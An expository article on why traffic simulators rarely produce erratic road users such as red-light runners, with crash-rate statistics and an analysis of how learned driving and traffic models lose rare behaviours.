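# Rare and Erratic Road-User Behaviour in Traffic Simulation, and Why Learned Driving Policies May Fail on It

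## How simulated traffic is driven and what counts as erratic behaviour

A traffic simulator is a program that moves vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over a digital road map, typically in steps of between a tenth of a second and a second. Engineers have long used simulators to study congestion. Developers of driverless cars also use them to train and test driving software, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a computer can cover far more kilometres than a test fleet. How useful this is depends on how the other road users in the simulation behave. Some people on real roads are drunk, distracted by a phone, enraged or otherwise behaving oddly, and software that has never encountered them may handle them badly.

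A developer can script a simulated car by hand to enter a junction on red while the driverless car under test has green. The test routes for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, include this case. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* describes a crossing vehicle that runs a red light while the car under test goes straight. ScenarioRunner's *List of Supported Scenarios* has a variant in which the crossing vehicle first waits at the light and then drives off, so the car under test has to stop despite its green.

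SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Its *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* lists the settings that govern conduct at junctions. The setting that lets a vehicle pass a red light is off by default (the example given for switching it on is an ambulance), and the probability that a driver ignores a vehicle with right of way defaults to zero. Unless these settings are changed, ordinary background traffic will never include a driver who simply disregards a red light, however much traffic is simulated.

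### The vehicle under test and how it learns

CARLA's tutorial *Traffic manager* calls the car that engineers are training or controlling the "ego vehicle", to distinguish it from the rest of the traffic. A driving policy controls this car, using a learned function, usually a neural network, to turn the car's observations (the map, the positions and speeds of other road users, sometimes raw camera images) into steering and acceleration.

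Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, set out its simplest form, behaviour cloning. The data are $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a human took in it, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the average error

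$$\frac{\ell(\pi_\theta(s_1), a_1) + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_2), a_2) + \dots + \ell(\pi_\theta(s_N), a_N)}{N}$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the human's. A situation that the recordings lack adds nothing to the sum, so training puts no direct pressure on what the policy does there.

Reinforcement learning can train a driving policy without recordings. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, such as points for progress and a large deduction for a collision. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A policy trained this way learns about other drivers only from the road users in its simulator.

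In closed-loop simulation, the policy gets a new observation at each step, and the action it chooses for the ego vehicle affects what happens next. An open-loop test only compares the path a policy proposes with the recorded path, so small errors can't build into large ones.

### Four ways of moving the other cars

Even when the ego vehicle is simulated in closed loop, developers must still choose how other road users behave. They use four main methods, which differ most visibly when the ego vehicle stops suddenly, for no apparent reason, with another car close behind.

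Under log replay, the car behind the ego vehicle repeats a recorded movement. It does not brake in response to the ego vehicle, so it can hit it from behind. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far this distorts a test by running four driving policies through reconstructed street scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with the same vehicles able to brake for an obstacle. Episodes with a collision that was not the ego vehicle's fault fell from 195 to 9 out of 656. Almost all of those crashes under replay were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle (above 4 m/s²). Most happened without an emergency stop, simply because the ego vehicle departed from what the human driver in the recording had done.

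*Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis et al., 2024) describes replayed road users as more aggressive than real ones. They are still a poor model of inattentive drivers, because a driver reading a message eventually looks up and can react, while a replayed driver never reacts.

Rule-driven cars compute their next move from a formula, very often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead. When the ego vehicle stops, an IDM car behind it brakes at once, as hard as the formula specifies. It cannot swerve out of its lane, because the formula governs only motion along the path. The nuPlan benchmark, a standard test built on recorded driving, offers both replayed cars and IDM cars. Its pedestrians and cyclists never react to the ego vehicle because, according to *Towards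 learning-based planning* (2024), their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

A learned traffic model is a neural network trained on recorded driving to move the simulated road users. When the ego vehicle brakes, a learned car behind it does roughly what recorded drivers did in similar scenes. Usually it brakes too, perhaps after a human delay and perhaps with some steering. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and found that they would adjust a turn to avoid a conflict, and yield at a junction where the IDM car forced its way through. Recorded human drives scored 94 among the learned cars and 76 among the IDM cars on the same scenes, which suggests that the IDM cars were interfering with good driving. A sudden stop in an empty street is harder for the network to handle. If the recordings contain hardly any such stops, it has to extrapolate,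 and a sensible result isn't guaranteed.

The last method, self-play, is reinforcement learning in which the other road users are copies of the policy in training. Every copy loses reward for collisions, so the car behind learns to brake or swerve, and after enough practice it should do so competently. But it has practised only with the way its copies brake, so neither car has experienced a stop that no copy would ever make.

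These methods can be combined. The reactive cars that Li and colleagues used follow their recorded path and speed until something blocks them, and then IDM takes over. Ransiek and colleagues also include a newer family of methods, in which a large language model turns a verbal description of a driver into actions, though in 2024 long computing times often made this impractical.

### What the Intelligent Driver Model leaves out

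So much reactive traffic runs on IDM that its formula is worth going through term by term. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published it in 2000 to reproduce jams on German motorways. In its usual form the acceleration of a car is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

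Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The other symbols are constants that describe the driver: the desired speed $v_0$, the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$, the preferred time gap $T$ and the distance $s_0$ kept at a standstill. The first two terms in the bracket bring the car up to its desired speed. The third reduces its acceleration, and grows quickly once the gap $s$ is shorter than the desired gap $s^*$.

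*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives a normal driver the values $a = 1.4$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $T = 1.5$ s and $s_0 = 2$ m. If this driver is travelling at the desired speed of 50 km/h and is 50 m from a standing obstacle, the desired gap is about 80 m and the formula gives braking of 3.6 m/s², nearly twice the 1.9 m/s² needed to stop in time. In the same situation, the paper's aggressive driver ($a = 2$, $b = 3$, $T = 1$, $s_0 = 1$) would initially brake at about 2.4 m/s², which is gentler but still more than needed.

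When a car needs to brake harder than the comfortable deceleration $b$, IDM by design makes it brake harder than necessary. If stopping short of an obstacle takes a constant deceleration $b_k$, an IDM car approaching at speed brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$, so with $b = 2$ m/s² it brakes at 8 m/s² when 4 m/s² would be enough. Treiber and colleagues credit this behaviour with making the model collision-free. In *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) add the condition that the braking must stay within what a real car can do, and conclude that IDM is "not suitable for evaluating driving safety".

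The formula has no terms for driver error. It uses the true current values of speed, gap and closing speed, so the simulated driver reacts without delay and never misjudges a distance. It has no random term, so the driver never has a lapse. Aggressive and timid drivers differ only in the formula's constants and are equally attentive. The formula also has no terms for traffic lights, right of way or lane markings, so rules have to be added from outside. When a light turns amber, Kesting and colleagues place a stationary "virtual" vehicle at the stop line if the driver could still stop without braking too hard, and the formula makes the car stop behind it. To make a car run a red light, a programmer has to remove the virtual vehicle deliberately.

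These simplifications were deliberate. Kesting and colleagues wrote that the traditional models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, and that any crashes in a simulation run come from unstable models or from kinematics and have no explanatory value. According to *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, such models take exactly the same inputs as adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and arguably describe it better than they describe human drivers.

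Later versions add some human traits. The Human Driver Model includes reaction times and estimation errors, but its drivers also watch several cars ahead and extrapolate what they will do. These additions offset one another, so traffic flows much as it did before. This is a welcome result for studying jams, but it is little help in simulating an individual driver whose anticipation fails.

### Kinds of erratic behaviour

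Erratic behaviour is road-user behaviour that a competent driver would not expect in the situation at hand. It takes in cyclists and pedestrians as well as drivers, and it is useful to sort it by cause:

- deliberate rule-breaking, such as running a red light to save time or racing on a public street;
- inattention or late reaction, as when a driver reading a message brakes two seconds after everyone else;
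- impairment by alcohol, drugs, illness or fatigue, which can combine slow reactions with poor judgement and weaving;
- legal but unusual actions: a driver who stops on a clear road to look at a house number, a pedestrian who turns back halfway across.

These causes overlap, and any of several can produce the same movement. The driver who runs the red light in our example may be in a hurry, may not have seen the light, or may be drunk. The cause matters to the ego vehicle because it affects what the other driver does in the next two seconds. A driver who runs the light deliberately is probably watching for cross traffic and may brake or swerve, while a distracted driver won't react until it is too late. A simulation that reproduces the entry on red but makes the offending driver perfectly aware of the ego vehicle therefore covers only the less dangerous case.

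Simulators cover these causes unevenly. SUMO's *Safety* describes a setting for passing red lights, a module for driver imperfection, and scheduled stops that can force unexpected braking. The setting for the probability of ignoring a vehicle with right of way is a poor model of inattention, because the program makes a new random draw at every simulation step and real distraction does not switch on and off that quickly. With the probability at one half and steps of a tenth of a second, an unbroken lapse of two seconds would require twenty draws in a row to come out the same way, a chance of about one in a million.

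### Rare, dangerous and erratic

Writing on driverless cars often uses "rare", "dangerous" and "erratic" together, but they mean different things. A house moving slowly on a lorry under police escort is rare, but it is not very dangerous, and the flashing lights warn other drivers to expect it. Turning across oncoming traffic is dangerous but common. A driver who sits at a green light for several seconds, looking at a phone, is behaving erratically, but this is also common and seldom hurts anyone. A simulator can therefore produce many near-misses without any erratic behaviour, and a collection of rare scenes may be harmless.

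Time to collision measures one part of danger, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. If an ego vehicle at 15 m/s is 20 m behind a car doing 10 m/s, it closes the gap at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the car ahead were stationary, it would be 1.3 seconds. At equal speeds the measure is undefined, so it does not capture the danger of following two metres behind another car on a motorway.

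Time to collision also applies to crossing paths. Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 m from the crossing point at 15 m/s, and a red-light runner is 24 m from it at 12 m/s. Both would arrive in 2 seconds. A policy that reacts instantly can stop in time by braking at 3.75 m/s², but one that reacts a second later needs 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop on a dry road. If the red-light runner is 60 m away instead, it arrives after 5 seconds, long after the ego vehicle has gone. The time to collision is then undefined, even though the red-light runner is driving just as erratically.

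### Too seldom, or impossible

A simulator can lack red-light runners for two reasons. The first is that the behaviour occurs too rarely. If it happens once in ten million kilometres, a billion kilometres contain about a hundred cases, and if the ego vehicle is near enough to be affected in one case out of a hundred, the policy meets only one. Running more simulation helps, as does any method that makes the event more frequent. The second reason is that the simulated cars have zero probability of running a red light. No amount of simulation will then produce a case, and the only remedy is to change how the other cars are controlled.

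SUMO with its default settings belongs to the second kind. A CARLA user can move to the first kind with one line of code. The example in CARLA's tutorial gives each background car a random probability, up to 50%, of ignoring traffic lights. The cars' collision avoidance stays on, however, so the simulation still lacks drivers who run a light without noticing the ego vehicle.

Under log replay, a red-light runner appears only if one was recorded. It crosses at the same second in every run, so an ego vehicle that reaches the junction a little later than the recording car did will pass safely behind it.

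With learned traffic models and self-play, it is harder to tell which behaviours the simulation can produce, because no written rule forbids any of them. A network may still give running a red light a probability so small that no feasible amount of simulation would show it. The only way to find out is to run the simulation and count how often the behaviour occurs.

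## How often people drive erratically and what that means for random sampling

A count of red-light runners in a simulator means little unless it can be compared with a count from real roads. The two main sources of real-world data are crash records, kept by police forces and government agencies, and naturalistic driving data, which researchers collect by putting cameras in ordinary people's cars and recording everything the drivers do for months. Naturalistic driving data has far more detail than crash records but covers far less driving.

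### Cameras in ordinary cars

The first large study of this kind, *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), took place around Washington, DC. The researchers fitted 100 cars, 78 of them the participants' own, with five video channels, radar and accelerometers, and recorded 12 or 13 months of driving with no experimenter on board. This produced about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) of driving by 241 people. Software flagged moments such as very hard braking, and trained analysts watched 90 seconds of video around each one. They sorted the real conflicts into crashes, near-crashes (somebody had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a crash) and milder incidents. "Crash" covered any contact with a measurable transfer of energy, so hitting a kerb could count.

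A much larger successor, SHRP 2, recorded about 35 million miles of driving at six sites across the United States. *A Machine Learning Framework for Automated Accident Detection Based on Multimodal Sensors* reports that the SHRP 2 archive holds about 5.5 million trip files. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes among SHRP 2's 3,545 participants. The last column of the table below gives each study's approximate distance divided by its counts.

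| Study | Event | Count | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car | Police-reported crash | 15 | 215,000 km |
| 100-Car | Any crash | 82 | 39,000 km |
| 100-Car | Near-crash | 761 | 4,200 km |
| 100-Car | Milder incident | 8,295 | 390 km |
| SHRP 2 | Any crash | 1,465 | 38,000 km |
| SHRP 2 | Near-crash | 2,272 | 25,000 km |

The two crash rates agree closely. The near-crash rates differ by a factor of six, although both studies defined a near-crash by the need for a rapid evasive manoeuvre. Differences in drivers and roads may explain part of the gap, but how each team searched its recordings probably matters too. Dingus and colleagues tried to find a purely numerical test for near-crashes, but still needed a person to watch the video because the braking and closing speeds in a near-crash were virtually identical to those in many harmless situations.

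The 100-Car data also give a rough upper limit on how often red-light runners cause near-crashes. Vehicles crossing a participant's path at a junction led to no crashes, 27 near-crashes and 158 milder incidents, or about one near-crash per 120,000 km. This is an upper limit because an unknown share of those drivers had a green light or no light at all.

Distraction, on the other hand, is common. In the 100-Car study, the driver had looked away from the road just before almost 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes. *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*, a TheScienceBreaker article by the team that analysed 905 of the SHRP 2 crashes, reports that drivers were distracted for more than half of their driving time and that distraction doubled the risk of a crash. If drivers are distracted exactly half the time, two-thirds of crashes happen to distracted drivers, and a third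 of crashes would not have happened if every driver had been paying attention. A simulator in which every driver watches the road therefore gets half of ordinary driving wrong.

Other behaviour is much more dangerous while it lasts. Driving well above the speed limit multiplies the crash risk by about 13, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Few of the crashes involved following too closely.

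These studies miss some driving behaviour, including some of the worst. Dingus and colleagues deliberately avoided recruiting very safe or very unsafe drivers, though they did take extra young and high-mileage ones. They replaced a few participants during the study, in some cases because of repeated crashes in leased cars. They recorded conflicts between other vehicles but did not analyse them. The cameras that show a driver's eyes and hands film only the participant, so if another driver runs a red light in front of the participant's car, the recording shows the movement but not the cause.

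### What police records count

Police records cover entire countries, but they contain only the erratic driving that ended in a crash and came to the attention of the police. They omit, for example, a driver who runs a red light through an empty junction. A simulator's developer can therefore use them to count recorded crashes in which someone ran a red light, but not to estimate how often people run red lights.

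Police crash records often give only a vague cause. *Traffic Crash Characteristics in Shenzhen, China from 2014 to 2016* sorts about 237,000 police-recorded crashes into twenty causes. Driving in the opposite direction accounts for 0.6% of them. The two categories for disobeying signals, or the rules at junctions with signals, account for 0.3% of crashes and about 1.2% of deaths. But more than half of the crashes are under "other unsafe driver behavior", which could include many cases of red-light running, and there is no category for alcohol. The percentages are best read as lower limits for one city a decade ago.

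Drowsiness shows how large the undercount can be. US government statistics attribute only 1% to 2% of crashes to it, but *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) notes that many studies suggest the problem is much bigger. In the 100-Car study, where analysts could watch the driver's face on video, drowsiness contributed to 12% of crashes. Video can miss cases too. Owens and colleagues measured eye closure before the SHRP 2 crashes, but their AAA Foundation brief excluded 204 of the 905 crashes, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes.

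Drivers may not report minor crashes because they are embarrassed or fear a higher insurance premium, as the US road-safety agency NHTSA noted in its follow-up to the 100-Car study. Reporting practice also varies between cities, and Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may distort crash comparisons for San Francisco.

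### Two crash rates that differ by a factor of 33

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for how often human drivers crash. For the United States as a whole, it gives one police-reported crash per about 829,000 km, and for San Francisco, one crash per 24,800 km.

The San Francisco figure comes from a study of ride-hail drivers by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), with General Motors and Virginia Tech. The study covered 5.6 million miles of driving between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data, limited to police-reported crashes, can't produce a rate suited to dense urban ride-hail driving.

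Much of the gap between the two figures comes from how they count crashes. The national figure divides the total distance driven by the number of crashes, and a crash between two cars counts once. The ride-hail figure is based on particular cars, so a crash counts once for each of those cars involved. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* calculates an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash for the United States in 2021. Counted per vehicle, the national figure is therefore closer to one police-reported crash per 460,000 km.

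The ride-hail study also counted minor bumps. The 100-Car study found 5.5 crashes for every one reported to the police, and applying that ratio lowers the national figure to about 84,000 km. The ratio is rough because it rests on only 15 police-reported crashes. When minor collisions are included, the count depends heavily on the threshold. Kusano and six co-authors (2023) found that counting only collisions that change a vehicle's speed by at least 1 mph excludes about half of those involving Waymo's driverless taxis.

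City driving explains some of the remaining factor of about 3.4. Kusano's human benchmark for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles is 4.68 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles (one per 344,000 km), which is 1.3 times the national rate per vehicle. Differences between places can be much bigger. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found nearly 3.5 times as many injury crashes per mile on Atlanta's freeways as on Phoenix's.

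Some of the remainder may come from the estimate itself. UMTRI and Virginia Tech used different methods to detect crashes, disagreed about the minor ones, and combined their counts in a statistical model. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that the model's assumptions would make ride-hail drivers look worse than they are, and that the final rate for the city is higher than the one the team had "high confidence" in for a smaller area. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, used the result as the human standard for its own fleet, so a high human crash rate made its fleet look better. The rate for more serious crashes, one per 85,027 miles (137,000 km), is more reliable because the two detection methods agreed on those.

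Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The lower one is roughly right for how often a simulated city car should touch something. For crashes serious enough to involve the police, the higher one is closer, after the correction for vehicles per crash.

### How much driving a random sample needs

Suppose that every kilometre carries the same small probability $p$ of a crash, independently of every other kilometre. After $N$ kilometres, the natural estimate of $p$ is the number of crashes divided by $N$. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing this by $p$ gives the relative error $e$, and solving for $N$ gives

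$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}$$

With $p = 1/829{,}000$ and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is about 83 million km. That distance produces 100 crashes on average, and a count of 100 varies randomly by about 10, or 10%. At the ride-hail rate, the same precision requires about 2.5 million km.

Crashes aren't independent, because some people have far more than others. In the 100-Car study, about two-thirds of the drivers had no crash, while the 7% who each had three or four accounted for roughly two-fifths of all crashes. A sample with few drivers may include too many of these people or none. The figure of 83 million km is therefore optimistic for a sample that follows the same drivers over long distances.

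Recorded traffic for training is on a much smaller scale. Take the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a widely used collection of short scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, to hold 52 days of driving, and assume an average speed of 30 km/h. That makes

$$52 \times 24 \times 30 \approx 37{,}000 \text{ km}$$

In that distance, one would expect 0.05 crashes at the national rate and 1.5 at the ride-hail rate. Even at the ride-hail rate, there is a 22% chance that the dataset contains no crashes. The near-crash rates from SHRP 2 and the 100-Car study imply between 1.5 and 9 near-crashes. The expected number of near-crashes with a vehicle crossing at a junction is 0.3.

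These figures cover only the recording car. Its sensors also track the vehicles around it, so the dataset contains more than 37,000 km of driving. If ten moving vehicles were in view at any one time, the range would rise to between 0.5 and 15 crashes. That is still very little to learn from, especially since the crashes may all be different.

### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the rarity of dangerous events makes driving data harder to learn from, in addition to increasing how much is needed. They define the "curse of rarity" as the combination of rare dangerous events and a very large number of variables, such as the weather, the road layout, and how each person nearby behaves.

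The number of variables matters because it makes the rare events different from one another. If ten features of a situation, such as the other car's speed, its direction, the light and the road surface, can each take three values, there are 59,049 combinations. A hundred crashes would be plenty for estimating a crash rate, but they would cover less than 0.2% of these combinations. Neural networks can generalise from one combination to another, which is why they do well on many problems with many variables. Liu and Feng claim that rarity weakens the training signal this generalisation depends on.

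Their argument goes as follows. At each step, training draws a batch of $n$ samples and works out how each one would change the network's parameters. Call the change that a sample suggests for one parameter $Y$. The network then moves by the average of $Y$ over the batch. Now let a fraction $\rho$ of all samples be safety-critical, and suppose that the uneventful ones contribute nothing on average. One could then set the uneventful samples to zero and still get the right average update, $\mu$. The difference is in the noise. If $Y$ is typically as large in critical samples as in uneventful ones, the variances of the two estimates are

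$$\frac{E[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n} \quad \text{(all samples)}, \qquad \frac{\rho\,E[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n} \quad \text{(critical samples only)}$$

and the first is at least $1/\rho$ times the second. With one critical sample in a million, the uneventful samples raise the variance at least a millionfold. They cancel out over a very long run, but in any single batch they leave a random remainder that can swamp the few samples that matter.

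Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which they define as a logarithm, $-\log_{10}\rho$. An event that is ten times rarer therefore makes the variance ten times larger. The sample-size formula above has the same dependence on $1/p$.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues updated their network with batches of 256,000 samples. If one sample in a million were critical, there would be about one for every four batches, and 77% of batches would contain none.

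The problem gets worse as a policy becomes safer, because it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022), in a longer preprint of the same title, argue that a policy needs to learn from near-misses in which the ego vehicle avoided a crash as well as from crashes, because comparing the two shows which actions helped. By the same reasoning, much of the recording before a crash is useless, since nothing dangerous has happened yet.

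This holds in practice only to the extent that uneventful samples change the network as much as critical ones do. Liu and Feng defend that assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Later, ordinary driving becomes predictable, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it then produces vanishingly small updates. This reduces the noise, but most of the computation is wasted. They therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, choosing those the network would learn least from. Even if this keeps every critical sample, such samples become at most five times more common, which is a small gain when only one in a million is critical to begin with.

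There is little direct evidence of this effect in driving policies. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but neither of Liu and Feng's two papers tests it on a driving policy. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, met the same difficulty when training networks to predict failures from data with more than 10,000 uneventful samples for every failure. The uneventful samples dominated the updates and biased the network towards predicting that nothing would go wrong. Removing the easy ones in stages improved the predictions, but the tests used a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker rather than a driving policy.

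Liu and Feng also note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, which counts against any strict version of their claim. At 30 km/h this is under 3,000 km, and even at the ride-hail crash rate, the expected number of crashes over that distance is only 0.12. Learner drivers evidently don't need a large sample of crashes. But they already have years of experience of how people behave when distracted, angry or drunk, and a policy that starts from nothing has to learn this from its training data.

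### Whether scale is enough

A simulator can make up for the shortage of data by simulating more driving. The largest run by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues covered 1.6 billion km. If humans had driven that distance, we would expect about 1,900 crashes at the national rate or 65,000 at the ride-hail rate. We would also expect about 13,000 near-crashes with a vehicle crossing at a junction, at the 100-Car rate. The distance is 19 times the 83 million km needed to estimate the national crash rate to within 10%. This is enough data for most purposes, and noise in individual batches matters less when a run averages over a trillion samples.

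The amount of driving is too small only for the very rarest events. The 2022 preprint puts the death rate for human driving at about one per 100 million miles. At that rate, 1.6 billion km would include about ten fatal events, which is enough to estimate their frequency only to within about a third and far too few to show a policy the different ways people die on the road.

However, these counts hold only if simulated road users behave erratically as often as real ones do. If a simulator makes some behaviour a hundred times too rare, 1.6 billion simulated kilometres contain only as much of it as 16 million real ones, and the 13,000 near-crashes at junctions shrink to about 130. If simulated drivers cannot run red lights, as under SUMO's default settings, the simulation will contain no near-crashes caused by red-light runners, however long it runs. Importance sampling, which draws rare events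 more often and then corrects for it, doesn't solve this problem because it can only draw events that the simulator can produce.

A long simulated run without a given behaviour also does not show that the behaviour is rare on real roads. If an event never occurs in $N$ independent kilometres, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about $3/N$ per kilometre. For 1.6 billion km, the limit is about one event per 530 million km, but it applies only to the simulated drivers.

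The number of crashes in a simulation is also a poor check, because it can match the real total even if the crashes have different causes. Of the 69 crashes that Dingus and colleagues could fully analyse, 24 involved only the participant's car, and 18 of those were kerb strikes or other light contact. Another 30 were conflicts with another vehicle in traffic, and 27 of those involved the vehicle directly ahead or behind, often one that had stopped. A simulator could match the human crash rate with kerb strikes and rear-end collisions and still contain no driver who runs a red light.

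A developer would have to compare each behaviour's frequency in the traffic model with its frequency on the road, which is difficult. Liu and Feng point out that when a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, even a tiny absolute error in the model is serious. A model whose probabilities are accurate to within one in 100,000 could make the behaviour eleven times as common as it really is, or leave it out entirely. The road data are hardly precise enough for this comparison either. The 100-Car study's count of 27 near-crashes with crossing vehicles has a random error of about 19%, and it doesn't separate drivers who ran a red light from those who were entitled to cross.

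## What traffic models learned from recorded driving leave out

Whether drivers in a learned traffic model ever run a red light depends on what the recordings contain, how much training rewards accuracy on rare cases, and how the program chooses each move. Developers often train the model further to avoid collisions, which makes dangerous behaviour even rarer. Yet researchers often find far too many crashes in the simulated traffic.

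### Predicting the next short movement

Many of these models work like the language models behind chatbots, but use short movements instead of words. *Apollo World* (Baidu World Model Team, 2026) describes one that moves the traffic in a simulator for Baidu's robotaxis. The team cut recorded paths into short segments and chose 2,048 of them as a vocabulary for vehicles, with separate vocabularies for cyclists and pedestrians. Each segment, or motion token, combines a displacement with a change of heading. The team then rewrote every recorded path as a series of tokens.

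During training, the network receives the map, the traffic lights, the recent movements of everyone in the scene and usually a goal for each road user. It assigns a probability to every token. If $a^*$ is the token that matches what a person actually did next, the loss for that prediction is

$$-\log P_\theta(a^* \mid \text{scene})$$

and, as in behaviour cloning, training makes the total as small as possible. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives 9.2.

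To simulate traffic, the program picks a token for each road user, moves them all, and feeds the new positions back into the network for the next prediction. Researchers call this continuation of a recorded scene a rollout. Small errors can build up during a rollout until cars are in positions that no recording contains. Baidu therefore trained its network a second time on histories the network had generated, still comparing the results with the recorded paths.

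### Where unusual moves disappear

Crashes are scarce in driving logs, and Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) noted in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the available data often contain only typical behaviour. Preparing the data can remove even more of the rare behaviour. Baidu smooths its recorded paths, limiting acceleration and how quickly the steering can change. This corrects tracking errors but could also soften a real emergency swerve.

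The vocabulary may be too limited for emergencies. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 169 tokens, each a combination of forward and sideways acceleration. The paper gives the acceleration limit as 3.6 m/s² in each direction, although its bin sizes imply about 6.75 m/s². Under either limit, no simulated driver can brake at 7.5 m/s², the braking that a late reaction to the red-light runner in our earlier example required.

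The loss gives the network little reason to get rare moves right. Suppose drivers make some odd move once in every 10,000 predictions, and the network gives it a probability of one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. The extra loss, averaged over all predictions, is about

$$10^{-4}\,\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-6}} - \left(10^{-4}-10^{-6}\right) \approx 0.00036$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained networks with losses of around 1.5. With the full dataset, going from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters changed the loss on unseen scenes by about 0.01, nearly thirty times as much as the near-disappearance of the odd move would. A developer watching the loss would not notice that the move had almost vanished. But the loss grows without limit as the move's predicted probability approaches zero, which keeps the network from ruling it out altogether. After this stage of training, unusual behaviour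 is therefore usually too rare rather than impossible.

The next step, choosing a token from the model's predictions, can make rare behaviour impossible. Baidu's program always takes the most probable token by default, so if nine drivers in ten would stop at a light that has just turned red and one would carry on, all ten simulated drivers stop.

Other programs choose at random, but only from a shortlist of the most probable moves. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, kept the 32 most probable of 2,048 motion tokens. At one T-junction, a car slowed down for no reason because none of the tokens for turning properly were on the shortlist, so this method can exclude even ordinary moves. But a shortlist is useful because many improbable moves are errors that no driver would make. In one model, the share of scenes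 containing a collision rose from 13.9% with 16 candidates to 19.4% with 64.

### What a collision penalty removes

Baidu's third stage of training is reinforcement learning. The heaviest penalties are for overlapping another road user and for crossing a hard boundary such as a barrier. Smaller penalties apply to passing too close, straying from the recorded path and driving more slowly than the recorded driver. This stage cut the collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, and the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle from 0.32% to 0.07%.

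These collisions could have been model errors or human-like mistakes. The paper gives no human collision rate, but the 100-Car study allows a rough estimate. A generous assumption is that each rollout lasted a minute and involved ten cars at 30 km/h, and that the reported rate counts every rollout with at least one collision. At one crash per 39,000 km, human drivers would then crash in about 0.013% of rollouts. Almost all of the 0.91 percentage points that the training removed must therefore have been model errors, as must most of the remaining collisions.

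Even so, the realistic mistakes may not have survived. The penalty is the same whether a car slides sideways into the car beside it or crashes because its driver looked up too late, so training discourages both. Eliminating every realistic crash would have changed the reported rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The simulator also has a collision safeguard, which the team switched off for these measurements. It checks each predicted move, and if it finds a collision, a conventional planning program takes over that road user until the network's predictions are safe again. The planner would usually stop an inattentive driver from hitting the ego vehicle.

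Baidu also tested the network on scenes built around recorded conflicts. Every run with replayed traffic ended in a collision, while 93.68% of runs with traffic that could react had none. Many of the replay collisions were probably artefacts, like the rear-end crashes that Li and colleagues found, but a model with drivers unrealistically good at avoiding collisions would produce the same drop.

Users can make the traffic more dangerous by choosing a more aggressive setting, which makes the program sample from the more probable tokens and favour those with high speed, hard acceleration or a small gap to the ego vehicle. In a set of dense scenes, the ego vehicle's collision rate rose from 3.8% under the default setting to 15.6% under the most aggressive one. The team doesn't report whether these crashes resemble real ones.

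Another part of the system adds new vehicles to a scene. Baidu reports that these cover 99.4% of recorded "behavior modes", but there are only three modes (stationary, moving straight and turning). A separate check for irregular paths, such as very long steps, very sharp turns or driving well outside the road, flags 1.3% of recorded road users and 0.6% of generated ones. Generated road users are therefore flagged less than half as often, although some of the recorded irregularities will be tracking errors.

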